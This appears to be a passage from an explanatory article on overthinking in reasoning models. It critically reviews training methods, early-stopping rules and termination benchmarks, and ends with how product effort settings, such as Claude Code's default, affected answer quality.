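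Lee and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Nvidia model and tested it on four sets of difficult mathematics problems. Its average accuracy was 55.7% before training, 57.0% after GRPO and 58.1% after DR-GRPO, a variant that corrects a length bias. DR-GRPO with DASH reached 59.5%. GRPO with a plain bonus for short correct answers reached 56.9%, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 was lower than before training.

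Adding DASH to DR-GRPO raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 62.2% to 65.3% but lowered it on AIME 2025 from 50.3% to 47.5%. The paper's conclusion nevertheless says DASH had the best accuracy on AIME 2025.

Compared with DR-GRPO, DASH changed the content of responses but did not shorten them. Phrases that signal an abandoned approach, such as "alternatively", fell by 41%, and phrases that point out a contradiction rose by 13%. The drop in the first kind of phrase is not necessarily an improvement, because about half of the switches between approaches were justified on puzzles with known dead ends.

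The main results also don't establish whether DASH reduces harmful overthinking, because they omit how often the model still replaced a right answer with a wrong one. They cover only accuracy and how often it corrected an earlier wrong answer. The method also needs problems with checkable answers, and traces that state those answers along the way.

### Do models know when to stop?

At every point in a trace, a model gives some probability to the marker that ends its thinking. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, argue that reasoning models do know when to stop and that ordinary sampling obscures this. They score a partial trace by its average log-probability:

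Φ = (1/k) Σ log P(yᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the i-th token and k is the number of tokens so far. Their search develops several partial traces in parallel and keeps those with the highest Φ. Suppose the first 499 tokens of a trace have an average log-probability of −0.1, and the end marker has only a 10% chance of coming next. Ordinary sampling would usually continue, but adding the marker lowers the average only to about −0.104, so the search may well keep the version that ends there.

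On 100 MATH500 problems, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B got 84% right with ordinary sampling and 92% with the search, and its responses shrank from 3,419 to 2,609 tokens. In the traces that the search kept, the end marker consistently ranked first among the candidates when it appeared.

The comparison probably makes the search look better than it is. Responses were limited to 10,000 tokens, so shorter ones were more likely to finish. Ordinary sampling also used a temperature of 1, which makes unlikely words more common than the 0.6 that other researchers use for this model.

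"Know" is also a strong word for what the experiment found. A high Φ means that the text is probable, not that the answer is right. A model could assign just as high a probability to ending its trace after reaching a wrong answer.

The search takes extra computing, so Huang and colleagues used a version of it to train models, a method they call SAGE-RL. For each training question, the model writes six responses in the ordinary way and two with the search. The searched responses are shorter and more often correct, so the reward moves the model towards them. The table compares models before training, after ordinary GRPO and after GRPO with the searched responses:

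| Model | Test | Before | GRPO | SAGE-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH500 | 91.6%, 3,871 tokens | 92.0%, 3,219 tokens | 93.0%, 2,141 tokens |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME 2025 | 37.1%, 12,540 tokens | 38.4%, 10,123 tokens | 38.0%, 6,583 tokens |
| Qwen3-8B | MATH500 | 94.4%, 5,640 tokens | 93.6%, 4,470 tokens | 95.0%, 3,015 tokens |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 67.3%, 18,342 tokens | 66.6%, 13,981 tokens | 66.6%, 10,052 tokens |

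These results are better than most length training achieves, since large savings came with little or no loss of accuracy. Ordinary training accounts for part of the saving, about half of it in the last row. The version of Qwen3-8B that used 9,183 tokens on AIME 2025 was trained with a different algorithm, and its accuracy fell slightly, from 67.3% to 66.0%. The Decoder's *Study shows why reasoning models often think far beyond the solution* mistakenly reports that the model halved its length to that figure without losing accuracy.

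SAGE-RL reduces redundant overthinking. After training, correct responses more often ended right after the first correct answer. Huang and colleagues calculated this only for correct responses, so the result doesn't show whether SAGE-RL reduces harmful overthinking. Training also made the models' outputs less varied, which could make repeated attempts agree more often on both wrong and right answers.

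### Stopping a trace while it runs

Developers can stop a model's reasoning early without retraining it. Caldarella and colleagues tested a rule that makes the model give an answer after every step and stops the trace once that answer has stayed the same for K steps. If the answers in a trace were €24, €6, €8, €8, €8 and €16, K = 2 would stop the model at €8, the right answer, while K = 5 would let it continue to €16. But if the model had answered €16 three times in a row before finding €8, K = 2 would have stopped it at the wrong answer.

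These are the averages for the models that reason about images:

| Rule | Accuracy | Steps per trace | Harmful overthinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | 66.5% | 17.2 | 10.1% |
| Stop after 5 unchanged steps | 64.3% | 8.9 | 18.4% |
| Stop after 2 unchanged steps | 63.2% | 5.1 | 14.1% |

The rule cut the length by half or more, but harmful overthinking rose and accuracy fell. The milder wording in the paper's abstract is that the rule failed to reduce harmful overthinking.

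The exact rates of harm are doubtful, though. Accuracy plus harmful overthinking gives the share of questions that the model had right at some point. Stopping a trace early can't add right answers to it, yet this share rises from 76.6% without early stopping to 82.7% with a K of 5. The researchers may have used different traces or averaged the results differently. The fall in accuracy still shows that the rule stopped more traces at a wrong answer than it saved from losing a right one.

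A stable answer can still be wrong, so a rule that stops the model once its answer is stable removes later steps that would have corrected a mistake, as well as checks that would have changed nothing.

### How much a better rule could save

In October 2026, *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* compared stopping rules with the best results that each type of rule could achieve. The researchers sampled 16 traces per question from six models, on mathematics, science and programming tests. They cut each trace about every 256 tokens and generated 16 answers at each cut, a procedure they call step-wise truncation probing. They then calculated two measures:

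Overthinking ratio = 1 − L(k*) / L(n)

Accuracy degradation = P(k*) − P(n)

L is the number of thinking tokens up to a cut, and P is the share of correct answers at that cut. k* is the earliest cut where P is highest, and n is the end of the trace. If accuracy on an 8,000-token trace first peaks at 3,000 tokens, with 15 of 16 answers correct, and falls to 13 of 16 by the end, the overthinking ratio is 62.5% and the accuracy degradation is 12.5 percentage points.

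On average, 64.3% of the tokens came after the best cut (the overthinking ratio), and accuracy was 9 points lower at the end than at that cut. A higher overthinking ratio did not always come with a larger loss of accuracy. MATH500 had the highest ratio, 78.8%, but lost only 1.8 points, while GPQA had a ratio of 61.4% and lost 17 points.

Both measures are probably too high because k* is chosen partly by luck. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering correctly at each of 32 cuts, about the number in an average trace. With 16 answers sampled at each cut, there is a 60% chance that all 16 are right at one or more cuts. The trace would then seem to lose about 20 points by the end, although its real accuracy never changed. When the researchers used only 4 of the 16 answers at each cut, the average degradation rose from 9.0 to 11.1 points and the ratio from 64.3% to 74.7%. Luck can also inflate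 the measures more on GPQA, where the models were right about 63% of the time, than on MATH500, where they were right about 95% of the time.

The researchers then used the answer key to find the best possible choices for three types of rule. With full thinking, accuracy was 72.3%.

| Type of rule | What it decides | Tokens needed to match full thinking | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
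| Routing | Whether to think at all on each question | 71.4% | 73% |
| Fixed budget | A token limit for each question | 35.0% | 76% |
| Early exit | When to stop each trace | 14.2% | 81% |

Early exit was certain to perform best, because it can make any choice the other two can, and others besides. It also benefits most from lucky cuts, since it can choose the luckiest one in every trace. Deciding trace by trace is still justified, because one limit will often suit neither of two traces from the same model on the same question. The overthinking ratios of such pairs differed by 20 percentage points on average.

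The researchers also tested one public method of each type, without the answer key, and all three fell short of these ceilings. The early-exit method, ThinkBrake, compares the end marker with the most likely alternative and stops if the gap is small enough:

log P(most likely other token) − log P(end marker) ≤ threshold

If "Wait" has a 40% chance of coming next and the end marker has a 20% chance, the gap between their log probabilities is log 2, or about 0.69. A threshold of 1 would end the trace, and a threshold of 0.5 would let it continue. Raising the threshold saves more tokens but stops more unfinished traces.

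Aggarwal and colleagues tested a router that sorted questions into simple and complex ones to choose between non-thinking and thinking modes. Qwen3 models had an average combined score of about 24 on OptimalThinkingBench whether they always thought or never did. The router raised it to 46.9, and perfect sorting would have raised it to 61.2. But the router sent some hard questions to non-thinking mode, which lowered accuracy on hard questions from 45.9% to 41.7%.

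None of these stopping rules helps a model that gives up on a good idea. The penalty on words that signal a change of approach is meant to help, but its results are mixed. Other remedies use several complete attempts, keeping the shortest trace, averaging the answers or selecting among an agent's runs. Still others change the agent's interface, for example by adding function calling.

### Effort settings in products

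In products, the usual control is an effort setting, and its default affects everyone who doesn't change it. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default in Claude Code, its coding agent, from high to medium. At high effort, some users had waited so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic later called the change wrong. It restored the old default on 7 April, according to gu-log (2026), a blog that quotes the company's account.

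In the meantime, users had complained that answers had become less accurate or less nuanced. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) describes the side-by-side outputs and benchmark results they posted as evidence. Some suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power. The company confirmed that it had changed the default but denied that a shortage of computing power was the reason.

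Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) is a first-hand report that lower effort made a product worse, but it doesn't show by how much. It traces the complaints to three changes, which lowered effort, removed the model's earlier reasoning from its prompt, and altered the standing instructions to make the model less wordy. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) points out that the changes reached different users at different times, so the symptoms varied widely. It is plausible that lower effort hurt quality, since most newer agents solve more tasks at higher effort.

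A single default can't suit every user. Fortune (2026) reports that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, planned to test high effort as the default for business customers, even though it would use more tokens and take longer. Claude Code users could change the setting, but people with Pro subscriptions to Anthropic's desktop app or its Cowork product could not. For them, a lower default shortened the wait on easy tasks but increased the risk of too little thinking on hard ones.

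In early February, Claude Opus 4.6 introduced "adaptive thinking", which lets the model decide how much to reason. Caldarella and colleagues provide some evidence on this approach from two smaller models. DualMind-VLM, which was trained to choose whether to reason, wrote about half as many steps as VL-Rethinker, whose training encourages thinking. Their accuracy was almost the same (66.3% and 66.6%), and DualMind-VLM had less harmful overthinking (8.6% against 11.1%). The two models differ in other ways, so the choice of when to reason may not explain the gap.

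To decide well how long to think, a model has to estimate how hard a question is, and superficial features can mislead it. Aggarwal and colleagues found that models thought much longer about simple facts when the answer was a number, but four of the five models tested were no more accurate as a result. Each irrelevant option the researchers added to easy multiple-choice questions increased thinking by about 42 tokens.
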